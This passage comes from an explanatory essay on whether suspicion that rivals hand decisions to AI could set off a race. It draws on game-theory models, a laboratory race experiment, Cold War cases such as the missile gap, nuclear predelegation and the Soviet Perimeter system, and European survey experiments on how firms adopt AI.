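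Nineteen steps is a lot of reasoning to expect from a general or a company board. Schelling noted that a person can follow "he thinks I think" only as long as he has "the intellectual stamina". A board that stopped after three steps would have a suspicion of 6.6%. In the experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey described earlier, players also moved first much less often than this kind of reasoning predicts.

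The chain could still matter to people who never work through it. Schelling suggested that they may vaguely sense that a situation is explosive "and respond by exploding". The steps can also become actual decisions if actors hear about each other's choices. If 2% of the firms in an industry delegate and the others find out, the next most nervous firms may follow, even if no one thinks more than one step ahead.

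### Why independent types matter

Baliga and Sjöström assume that an actor can't infer its rival's cost of arming from its own. They argue that this cost depends on things specific to a country or leader, such as the leader's psychology, how much the leader would rather spend the money on fighting poverty, or whether the country can get nuclear material from the former Soviet Union. A cautious actor therefore can't reassure itself by thinking, "I would rather wait, so they probably would too."

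The result would be different if both sides had nearly the same cost and each knew this but didn't know the other's exact cost. Carlsson and van Damme studied such games in 1993. Suppose actors delegate if their cost is below some cutoff. An actor right at the cutoff thinks its rival's cost is equally likely to be slightly above or below its own. Its suspicion is therefore about 50%, however many actors in the population are below the cutoff. It delegates if its cost is below the midpoint between μ and *d*, which is 57 in the first chain and 42 in the second.

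| | Unrelated costs | Nearly identical costs |
|---|---|---|
| First chain | 100% delegate | 57% delegate, and the rest can wait together |
| Second chain | 10% delegate | 42% delegate |

Similarity between rivals helps cautious actors in the first chain, because they know their rivals are cautious too. It does harm in the second chain, because an actor that isn't very cautious knows its rival isn't either. If the rivals' levels of caution were unrelated, that actor would probably have faced someone more cautious and could have waited to delegate.

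Delegation to AI probably falls between the two cases. Two lenders that buy the same AI model share much of the risk that it fails, but they may differ in their legal liability, their customers and how much their managers trust software. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold if actors share part of their costs, provided that the rest still differs enough between them.

The spiral also requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one actor's cost and it wasn't very low, there would be an equilibrium in which that actor waited, and so did any rival that preferred to wait when it trusted the other side to do the same. In the first chain, a publicly known cost of 4.2 on a scale of 0 to 100 would be high enough.

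### Fear of starting a race

The analysis so far has assumed a single decision, but real rivals usually face each other for years, and one that moves early may provoke a response it would have preferred to avoid. In *Arms Races and War*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, Balsgaard (2016) accounts for this by repeating Baliga and Sjöström's model indefinitely. Each side holds back as long as both have held back so far. If either arms, both arm from then on, except pacifists, who never arm.

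Balsgaard finds an equilibrium in which actors arm first only if they would arm against a trusted rival in a single encounter, and only some of those actors do. For the second chain, his formula puts the share that arms first at about 0.6% if actors value each period at 90% of the one before, compared with 10% when there is only one decision. Most of the aggressive 2% now hold back too, because a brief lead isn't worth a permanent race.

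In this setting, pacifists make a race more likely. If their share in the example rises from 18% to 50%, the share of actors who arm first doubles to about 1.2%, because aggressive actors are less likely to face retaliation. If there were only a single decision, the same change would reduce the share who arm from 10% to 3.8%, because actors would have fewer rivals to fear.

Balsgaard offers his model as one explanation for why far fewer states acquired nuclear weapons after the Second World War than people had predicted. The model is less reassuring about delegation to AI. Actors in it see after every period whether their rival has armed, so fear of retaliation restrains them. A firm or navy that can delegate in secret has much less reason to fear retaliation. The model also requires that a side that falls behind can catch up in the next period and that actors care enough about the future.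 If being second once means losing a war or leaving the market, there may be no next period. Balsgaard's proof that a restrained equilibrium exists also doesn't guarantee that actors will reach it.

### Rivals that back down

Suspicion may also make an actor less willing to delegate. Baliga and Sjöström show in their 2012 paper that this happens when the gain from arming alone is larger than the loss from being the only one not to arm. Some actors then prefer to arm if their rival holds back, and to hold back if it arms. Economists call such choices *strategic substitutes*, the opposite of strategic complements.

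Suppose that an actor gains 60 if only it delegates and loses 20 if only its rival does, and that costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The share who delegate is then 0.6 − 0.4*p*. If everyone trusted their rivals not to delegate, 60% would delegate, but if everyone were certain that their rival had delegated, only 20% would. The equilibrium is about 43%. In this case, a rumour that the rival has delegated would make an actor less likely to delegate. This might describe a market with room for only one automated service, or two nuclear powers that both think two automated launch systems would be far more dangerous than one.

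The two sides in a conflict can also respond differently to each other's actions. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. So we can't assume that a rival's delegation to AI always pushes a firm or military in the same direction.

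When choices are strategic complements, someone who wants a conflict can start one just by talking. The 2012 paper adds a "provocateur" who knows how cautious one side's leader is and can send a public message. The provocateur speaks only when that leader would normally hold back but could be frightened into arming. The other side hears the message and becomes very likely to arm, so the leader arms too. Silence also does harm, because the other side infers from it that the leader isn't one of these frightened moderates and is therefore more likely to be aggressive. Both leaders, even hawkish ones, would be better off without the provocateur. In a race to delegate, an official or contractor who wanted their own side to automate might be able to play this role.

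### When suspicion is not the cause

Suspicion makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether actors are in one depends on what they believe they would gain and lose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets this out in a deliberately neutral model.

Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means spending less effort on reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*. Each country prefers to accelerate whatever the other does if

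(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the left side is smaller than *c*, the countries are in a coordination game like the stag hunt.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a slower country has a 30% chance of winning against one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16 (0.2 × 80) before harm. If its rival is already accelerating, the country suffers the shared harm either way, as in Tan's model, so it accelerates too. If its rival is going slowly, accelerating would cause the harm. The tipping suspicion, above which the country accelerates, is therefore 1 − 16/*c*, where *c* is the harm to the country.

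| Harm the country expects from acceleration | Tipping suspicion |
|---|---|
| 10 | None: always accelerates |
| 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 84% |

Leaders who disagree about the harm may therefore be playing different games with the same technology. They may also disagree about how much caution slows them down. If a country thinks it would have a 45% chance of winning at the normal pace, accelerating gains it only 4, so its tipping suspicion is 60% even if it expects a harm of just 10.

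Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, but acknowledge that real countries may not. Differing views could make things much worse. If one country expects a harm of 10 and the other expects 100, the first accelerates regardless. If the second knows this, it is 100% sure that its rival will accelerate, so it accelerates too, even though it expects far more harm.

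The model also assumes that one country accelerating causes as much harm as both doing so. If the second country's acceleration added to the danger, the more worried country would have a reason to hold back even if its rival was already accelerating. The RAND model is about the speed of AI development, so applying it to delegation also means assuming that delegating early creates a similar shared danger.

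In a repeated version of the game, the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in every round until one develops AGI. With the figures above and an expected harm of 10, a country that accelerates against a slow rival gains 6 if AGI arrives in that round. If there is a 10% chance of this, going slowly is stable as long as it brings a country at least 0.67 more per round from ordinary progress than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 6. Countries that think AGI is close are therefore harder to restrain, even if they trust each other as much as before.

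People can also misjudge the game by leaving out an outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Leaving out that option makes building look best whatever the other side does, and hides the possibility that both might have preferred to save their money.

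### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race where speed brings risk. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 points more than safe development, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

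A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The results didn't support the main predictions the researchers had registered before the experiment. Players with a maximum risk of 90% didn't choose unsafe development significantly less often than those with a maximum of 60%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

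Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds that they would choose unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if their rival had just chosen it.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players further ahead more likely to continue unsafe development.

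These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. They also don't show that one player's move caused the other's, because both moves depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much unsafe development there would have been without competition.

Players in the experiment could see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so it provides good evidence about open races but little evidence about suspicion. A test of suspicion would have to hide the rival's moves and vary what players believed about them. The first round comes closest, because players chose before seeing anything. Those who chose unsafe development then were more likely to choose it later. They may have suspected their rivals, but they may also just have wanted the extra points.

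## What happened when states misjudged a rival in the past?

Unlike players in the race experiment, who could see their rivals' last moves, governments in the Second World War and the Cold War usually had to guess what their rivals were doing. Documents and interviews released since then show how accurate those guesses were. Suspicion led governments to build weapons in the cases of the German atomic bomb, the bomber and missile gaps, and the Soviet biological weapons programme. The case of nuclear launch authority bears most directly on AI because suspicion there led governments to delegate decisions.

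### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The evidence was indirect. Chemists in Berlin had recently discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 without knowing how far Germany had got with its own bomb. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) say this uncertainty was part of the reason the United States put development ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The project team calculated that this was improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Teller and others worried about it until after the first test.

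Germany was never close to building an atomic bomb. By early 1942 its army had decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research a few months before the Manhattan Project began. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

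The suspicion about Germany was wrong, but acting on it may still have been reasonable. If the harm of letting Hitler have the only atomic bomb would have been 100 times the benefit of waiting, any suspicion above about 1% justified going ahead. This argument no longer applied after the discovery in Strasbourg, yet the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he heard that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States then used the bomb against Japan, which nobody had suspected of being close to building one.

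### The bomber and missile gaps

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, spectators saw what looked like at least 20 of the new Soviet long-range bomber, the Bison. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that the Soviets had apparently flown the same 10 aircraft past in different formations, and that these were probably all they had. American analysts reasoned that 20 in the air meant up to 40 in total. In March 1956 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber, by mid-1959. It built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

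In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House could then refuse the Air Force's requests for extra bombers to catch up. But the flights were secret, so it couldn't tell the public how it knew, and the controversy continued.

By then the Soviet Union was working on intercontinental missiles. It tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of declassified documents, gives the predictions American agencies agreed on a year later and the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

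| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Predicted by most US agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Predicted by the US Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the missile gap was in America's favour.

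Evidence of the Soviet Union's true missile strength emerged in 1961. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Meanwhile, satellites were photographing the places where missiles could be. In September, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which reproduces the estimate. Their previous figure was 50 to 100, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. The Air Force disagreed and insisted on about 50.

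Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes bogus displays like the one in Moscow as "deterrence on the cheap". The Moscow display backfired on the Soviets by persuading a richer rival that it was behind. Soviet planners then reacted to the American lead. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that the Soviets sought nuclear superiority because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead. This fits the spiral model, although it doesn't show how much of the American build-up came from the false estimates.

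### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans had hidden theirs rather than ended it. Their own programme was hidden inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, so they could easily imagine American companies doing the same. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists later said that the risk of the United States catching up had encouraged them to favour performance over safety.

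The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviet biological weapons programme involved 50,000 people and was, as far as he could determine, the largest ever. It included a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce anthrax by the ton. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens.

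The Americans really had stopped making biological weapons, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, has said he realised this only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The West learned how large the Soviet programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American team found the factory at Stepnogorsk.

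The effect of the Soviet belief is much less clear than in the case of the missile gap. The Soviet programme began decades before the Americans renounced theirs. Scientists who had spent their careers violating a treaty also had an obvious reason to say they thought the other side was violating it. Soviet leaders may have encouraged the story without believing it.

### Who could launch nuclear weapons

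Both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would kill their leaders before they could order a response. If an enemy thought such an attack would prevent retaliation, it might be tempted to launch one. One solution was to let somebody else order the retaliation.

President Dwight Eisenhower gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which historians call *predelegation*, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In late 1959 he approved instructions that let a few top commanders use them if an attack left no time to consult the president or made consulting him impossible.

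*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) explains that commanders could use nuclear weapons without the president's approval only if an attack endangered American territory or major forces, and only until they could reach him or a successor. But the attack didn't have to be nuclear. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

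Eisenhower knew the danger and said that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He kept tightening the wording of the instructions so that nobody could take that authority by accident or because of false information, and only six or seven commanders were to read them.

John F. Kennedy kept the arrangement when he became president, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. It was still in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions that were basically the same. Research by the nuclear analyst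 Bruce Blair suggests that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

Whether the Soviets would have attacked first is still disputed. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that a first strike was never part of Soviet doctrine, though military leaders wanted to be able to strike if they saw the United States preparing to. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile expert, said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), that Soviet policy was basically to strike first in that situation. He said this was because experts didn't trust their systems to survive an attack and respond.

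Soviet leaders had good reasons to fear for their lives. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that made them targets, and Hoffman says American officials deliberately leaked this to them. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Hoffman found that in the third quarter of 1983 the Soviet commission for military industry held about 20 meetings on these missiles and none on President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield.

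The Pershing missiles seemed to leave Soviet leaders no time to decide. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet rocket forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that radar could confirm an attack by long-range missiles 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles there needed 60 seconds to get ready. The leaders therefore had almost 13 minutes to decide, but a Pershing could have killed them before that.

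The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a partly automatic system that went on duty in 1985. Hoffman explains that a leader who received a warning could switch it on instead of ordering an attack. Three or four officers in a deep bunker near Moscow would then check three things:

- whether someone had switched the system on
- whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders
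- whether seismic and other sensors showed nuclear strikes

If all three were true, the officers could fire rockets that would send launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. Machines gathered much of the evidence and passed on the order, but people decided whether to launch.

Soviet designers also considered a system that would work without the officers, and former officials disagree about whether it was built. Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that an automatic version, known as Dead Hand, was in place and would be switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later Surikov, whose team had designed the automatic trigger, said that nobody ever built it and that the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had stopped work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

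Surikov's version is more convincing because it matches Hoffman's research, which included conversations with Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter. But several people interviewed for the Pentagon study agreed with Korobushin, so some doubt remains.

Delegating in this way may have made war less likely. Eisenhower's commanders and the Soviet bunker crew could act only when their leaders were out of reach. A leader who knew that retaliation would happen anyway had less reason to launch at once on a doubtful warning. The National Security Archive says that presidents authorised predelegation partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. But both sides also accepted new ways for a war to start by mistake. RAND lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia.

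Perimeter could deter an attack only if the Americans knew about it, but the Soviets kept it secret. Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich told him the secrecy was "utter stupidity". Hoffman suspects the Soviets feared the Americans would target the system. Perimeter became public only in the early 1990s, after Yarynich described it to Bruce Blair. Until then, an American planner could have believed that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation. The danger in this case was that the United States would underestimate how much its rival had delegated.

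There is little sign that either superpower delegated launch authority because it thought the other had. Both feared an attack, and both kept their delegation secret. The closest thing to imitation is Korobushin's claim that, after the Americans had begun work on flying command posts that could transmit launch orders, the Soviets developed a "similar but better" system in 1977. But that is evidence that they copied equipment, not a decision to rely less on people. These cases support the idea that fear of an attack can lead to delegation, but they are weak evidence that suspecting a rival of delegating does too.

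### Why the estimates were wrong

Soviet secrecy made the missile gap hard to disprove, because American analysts had to show that missiles were absent from a huge country where few foreigners could travel. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large missile force would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. Inlow thought the lack of signs was hard to explain if such a force existed, but the Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

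The staged display in Moscow fooled analysts because they had little other evidence. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were partly true, since the Soviet Union had tested one first. Bird and Bird add that the boasts suited Americans who wanted a larger military budget, a more aggressive foreign policy or a new government.

Analysts often made worst-case estimates, treating what the Soviets could build as what they would build. They assumed one working factory in their lower missile forecasts and two in their higher ones. In January 1960 Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do. Senators were suspicious of the change and questioned the CIA's director about it for hours. Even the new method's forecasts were far too high, as the table shows.

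American analysts and Soviet generals both misjudged their rival by assuming that it thought as they did. The analysts expected Soviet bombers to develop in the same order as American ones, ending with a large fleet of jets like the B-52, but the Soviets put their effort into missiles instead. When the Soviets kept testing their first long-range missile, the analysts assumed that they would deploy it widely. In fact, the Soviets had decided that it was too cumbersome and were waiting for the next model. Soviet generals saw that American missile silos had less protection than their own and inferred that the missiles were meant for a first strike.

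Military agencies can gain from alarm about a rival. In 1960 the US Army and Navy predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 50 missiles by mid-1961. The Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for matching them, predicted about 200. The Army and Navy were competing for that money, so their lower figure doesn't prove they were more objective. Bird and Bird note that there was little evidence for any of the estimates.

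### When suspicion was right or made little difference

The Soviets were partly right about American plans. Burr and Savranskaya point out that the main American nuclear war plan consistently included an option to strike first on clear warning of a Soviet attack. Each side wanted this option because it feared the other had it.

American intelligence also judged some weapons much more accurately than others. The estimate that ended the missile gap confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Analysts admitted that they had underestimated how many of these the Soviets wanted. The analysts also predicted 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers by mid-1963, close to the later count of 91.

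Underestimates could be dangerous too. Hines and colleagues found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness but underestimated the chance that the Soviets would strike first if they thought an attack was coming. In a crisis, the United States might therefore have taken a precaution that Soviet leaders mistook for preparation for war. The West also underestimated the size of Biopreparat, which let the Soviet Union violate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for more than 15 years.

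Some build-ups had domestic causes, so better intelligence would not have prevented them. Former Soviet officials told Hines and colleagues that the arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and that rival design bureaus built several missiles for the same job. Industry officials objected to proposed cuts, saying that workers would lose their jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, wasn't entirely convinced that industry had this much influence.

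Soviet arms makers also used the rivalry with the United States to argue for projects they already wanted to build. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, they brought him a plan for a Soviet version of Reagan's missile shield. Hoffman, who has seen the plan, says it combined hundreds of projects they were already planning and would have cost billions of roubles. Gorbachev set it aside. He also considered overwhelming the American shield by putting 38 warheads on each of the largest Soviet missiles instead of 10, but decided against it. He tried to talk Reagan out of building the shield instead.

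## Do companies hand decisions to AI because they think competitors have?

Companies usually have to guess what their rivals are doing, as governments did in the Cold War. Unlike historians, researchers who study companies can correct some of these guesses and see what changes. In what economists call an information experiment, they ask firms how many of their competitors use AI, tell a randomly chosen half the true figure, and then ask all of them about their own plans. Because the firms that learn the figure are selected at random, ambitious firms that both watch their rivals and buy a lot of AI can't distort the result.

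Economists have run at least three such experiments on AI in Europe since 2024. All three are about buying or using AI, and none measured whether firms let it make any decisions.

### Telling firms the truth about their rivals

In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues added their experiment to the Bank of Italy's annual survey of companies with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms estimated the share of similarly sized companies in their sector that used AI or robots. The researchers then told half of the firms the share they had calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, all the firms said how many competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to do so themselves.

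On average, firms had underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points. Learning the true figure raised the share planning to use robots by 6.7 points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. It had no significant effect on plans for AI. The estimated changes were 2.1 points for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, and −0.2 points for generative AI, which produces text or images. These estimates are imprecise, so effects of up to about 7 points for predictive AI and 5 points for generative AI remain possible.

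The 6.7-point increase is less certain than it looks, partly because Cullen (2025), in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, registered the study only after the team had analysed these answers. The result is statistically significant by itself, but it would miss the usual threshold after a correction for testing three technologies. A much firmer estimate from the same data is that, for each point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors, learning the truth raised its chance of planning to use robots by about 0.24 points.

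*Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, asked 3,316 firms in twelve countries about AI alone in late 2025, using a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission run, mostly by telephone. Each firm estimated how many similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers told half of the firms the real figures.

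Firms that heard the figures planned to spend 10.13% of their investment over the next year on AI, compared with 8.33% among firms that didn't. For a firm investing €1 million, the difference is €18,000. The increase seems to have come entirely from beliefs about domestic competitors. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to put another 0.57 percentage points of its own investment into AI. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

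Some of the "real" figures were uncertain because they came from so few firms. The researchers divided firms into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The groups averaged 56 firms, but some had as few as three. The figure for larger Finnish construction firms, for example, was 75%, based on only eight responses. Firms can therefore change their plans in response to a quite uncertain figure.

The third experiment took place in Germany. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) describes a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three equal groups in June 2024. One group would learn about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, another how many firms in its own industry used AI, and the third would receive no information.

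Menkhoff then followed the firms over time and reports in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025) that the information made them more optimistic about how productive AI could be. Where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, the firms that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This is the best evidence that such information changes behaviour as well as plans. But the change came through beliefs about the technology, so the experiment doesn't show that firms adopted AI out of fear.

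News about competitors had a different effect. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many others in their industry used it. They may have expected tougher competition from rivals whose costs had also fallen. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business, perhaps because the news persuaded them that AI was useful and that they could benefit too. If they had thought they were falling behind, they would probably have become less optimistic.

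### Most firms thought their rivals were doing less

Surprisingly, firms in these experiments tended to underestimate their rivals' use of AI. In the Italian group that received no information, 93% underestimated their competitors' adoption by at least 2.5 points, and only 5% overestimated it by that much. If false suspicion were leading most companies to adopt AI, we would expect most to overestimate their rivals' adoption.

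Baumann and colleagues also found that most firms underestimated how many of their rivals had invested in AI, but their paper gives conflicting figures for the average gap. Its non-technical summary says more than 20 percentage points, while its introduction says 14 for domestic competitors and 7 for foreign ones. *Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, also gives the lower figures. These fit the data much better. Firms believed on average that about 16% of domestic competitors had invested in AI, when the true average was about 28%. For competitors in Germany, France and Italy, they believed the figure was about 21%, when it was about 25%. A gap of 20 points would require true figures of at least 36% and 41%.

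Italian firms that received no information expected 19% of similar companies to be using AI or robots by 2027, but 52% of these firms planned to use generative AI themselves by then. In the euro-area experiment, uninformed firms expected 24% of their domestic competitors to invest in AI over the next year, while about three-quarters of them planned to invest something themselves. Most of these firms planned to use AI while believing that most of their rivals would not, so a belief that everyone else is doing it can't be their main reason.

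One explanation is that a firm knows about its own small trials of AI but can't see anyone else's. In the Italian survey, most firms that used AI did so experimentally or in a limited way. A manager who says 15% of competitors use AI might be counting only serious users, and could then be roughly right. Cullen and colleagues asked about any use at all, and their true figure also included firms that had only planned to start by the end of 2024. Some of the 24.6-point gap may therefore come from differences in what people count as adoption, though probably not all of it.

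An average can also hide the firms that matter most. In the multiplier effect described earlier, a few nervous actors are enough to start a spiral if others are almost as nervous. Both surveys asked about similar companies in general, but a board may be worried about one rival, or about a start-up unlike its own company. A bank could correctly believe that few banks use AI to approve loans and still hurry because it thinks its largest competitor does.

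Firms tend to think that the leaders in AI are in other countries. In all twelve countries, they believed that German, French and Italian firms invested in AI more often than firms in their own country. In fact, the average share of firms investing was 25% in those three countries and 29% in the other nine. This is a little like the missile gap, except that hearing about foreign competitors changed firms' beliefs without changing their planned spending.

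### Why did only one of the surveys change AI plans?

The Italian experiment found no significant effect on AI plans, while the euro-area experiment found a clear one. Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak response in Italy. About half the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and firms may be more cautious about copying rivals that are still experimenting. Robots are an older technology, so a competitor that uses them has probably found that they work.

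Differences in the questions may matter more. The Italian survey asked whether a firm would use AI by 2027, and the euro-area survey asked how much of its investment would go to AI. A firm that already uses AI would answer yes to the Italian question whether or not it received news about its rivals, even if that news persuaded it to double its spending.

In the euro-area experiment, firms already using AI raised the planned share of investment by about 0.18 points for each point by which they had underestimated domestic competitors. Non-users raised it by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 70% of the euro-area firms already used AI in some form, compared with 28% in the Italian survey. The Italian survey therefore mostly covered non-users, the group that didn't react, and its question couldn't detect extra spending by existing users.

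When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned to invest in AI at all, they found no significant effect either. Their estimate is higher than the Italian ones, but all the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. They suggest that news about rivals leads firms that already use AI to spend more on it, but don't show whether it leads other firms to start using it.

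The Italian survey also asked about AI and robots together, so a manufacturer that learned many of its competitors used "AI or robots" might have thought of robots. Timing may have mattered too, because AI was spreading quickly in the months between the two surveys. Something peculiar to Italian firms is a less likely explanation, because in the euro-area experiment, firms in Germany, France and Italy taken together responded to domestic competitors at least as strongly as firms elsewhere. However, many firms in that group aren't Italian.

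Firms may have acted prematurely if they reacted out of fear, but not if they reacted because they had learned something about AI. Baumann and colleagues found a larger response in markets with many competitors than in concentrated ones (0.80 against 0.42), as one would expect if firms feared falling behind. But the difference is smaller than its margin of error, and for robots in Italy the pattern was reversed. Fear and learning could each explain why firms didn't respond to foreign ones, because domestic firms are closer competitors and their experience is also more relevant.

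Cullen and colleagues think firms invest too little because they don't know how much their competitors are doing. If so, the extra investment corrected a mistake. None of the three experiments measured whether the firms that moved faster would have done better by waiting.

### A spiral that dies out

The Italian results on robots can illustrate how far a spiral among firms might go. Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects the share of its competitors adopting robots to be one percentage point higher, its own chance of planning to use them rises by 0.704 percentage points. At that rate, if a subsidy persuaded an extra 10 firms in every 100 to adopt robots and everyone found out, about 7 more would follow, then about 5 more, and so on.

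| Round | Extra firms that adopt, per 100 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 33.8 |

The total is about 3.4 times the original 10, because 1/(1 − 0.704) is about 3.4. Adoption stops spreading because each firm that adopts leads fewer than one other firm to adopt, on average. The second chain in the earlier discussion of the multiplier effect stopped at 10% for the same reason.

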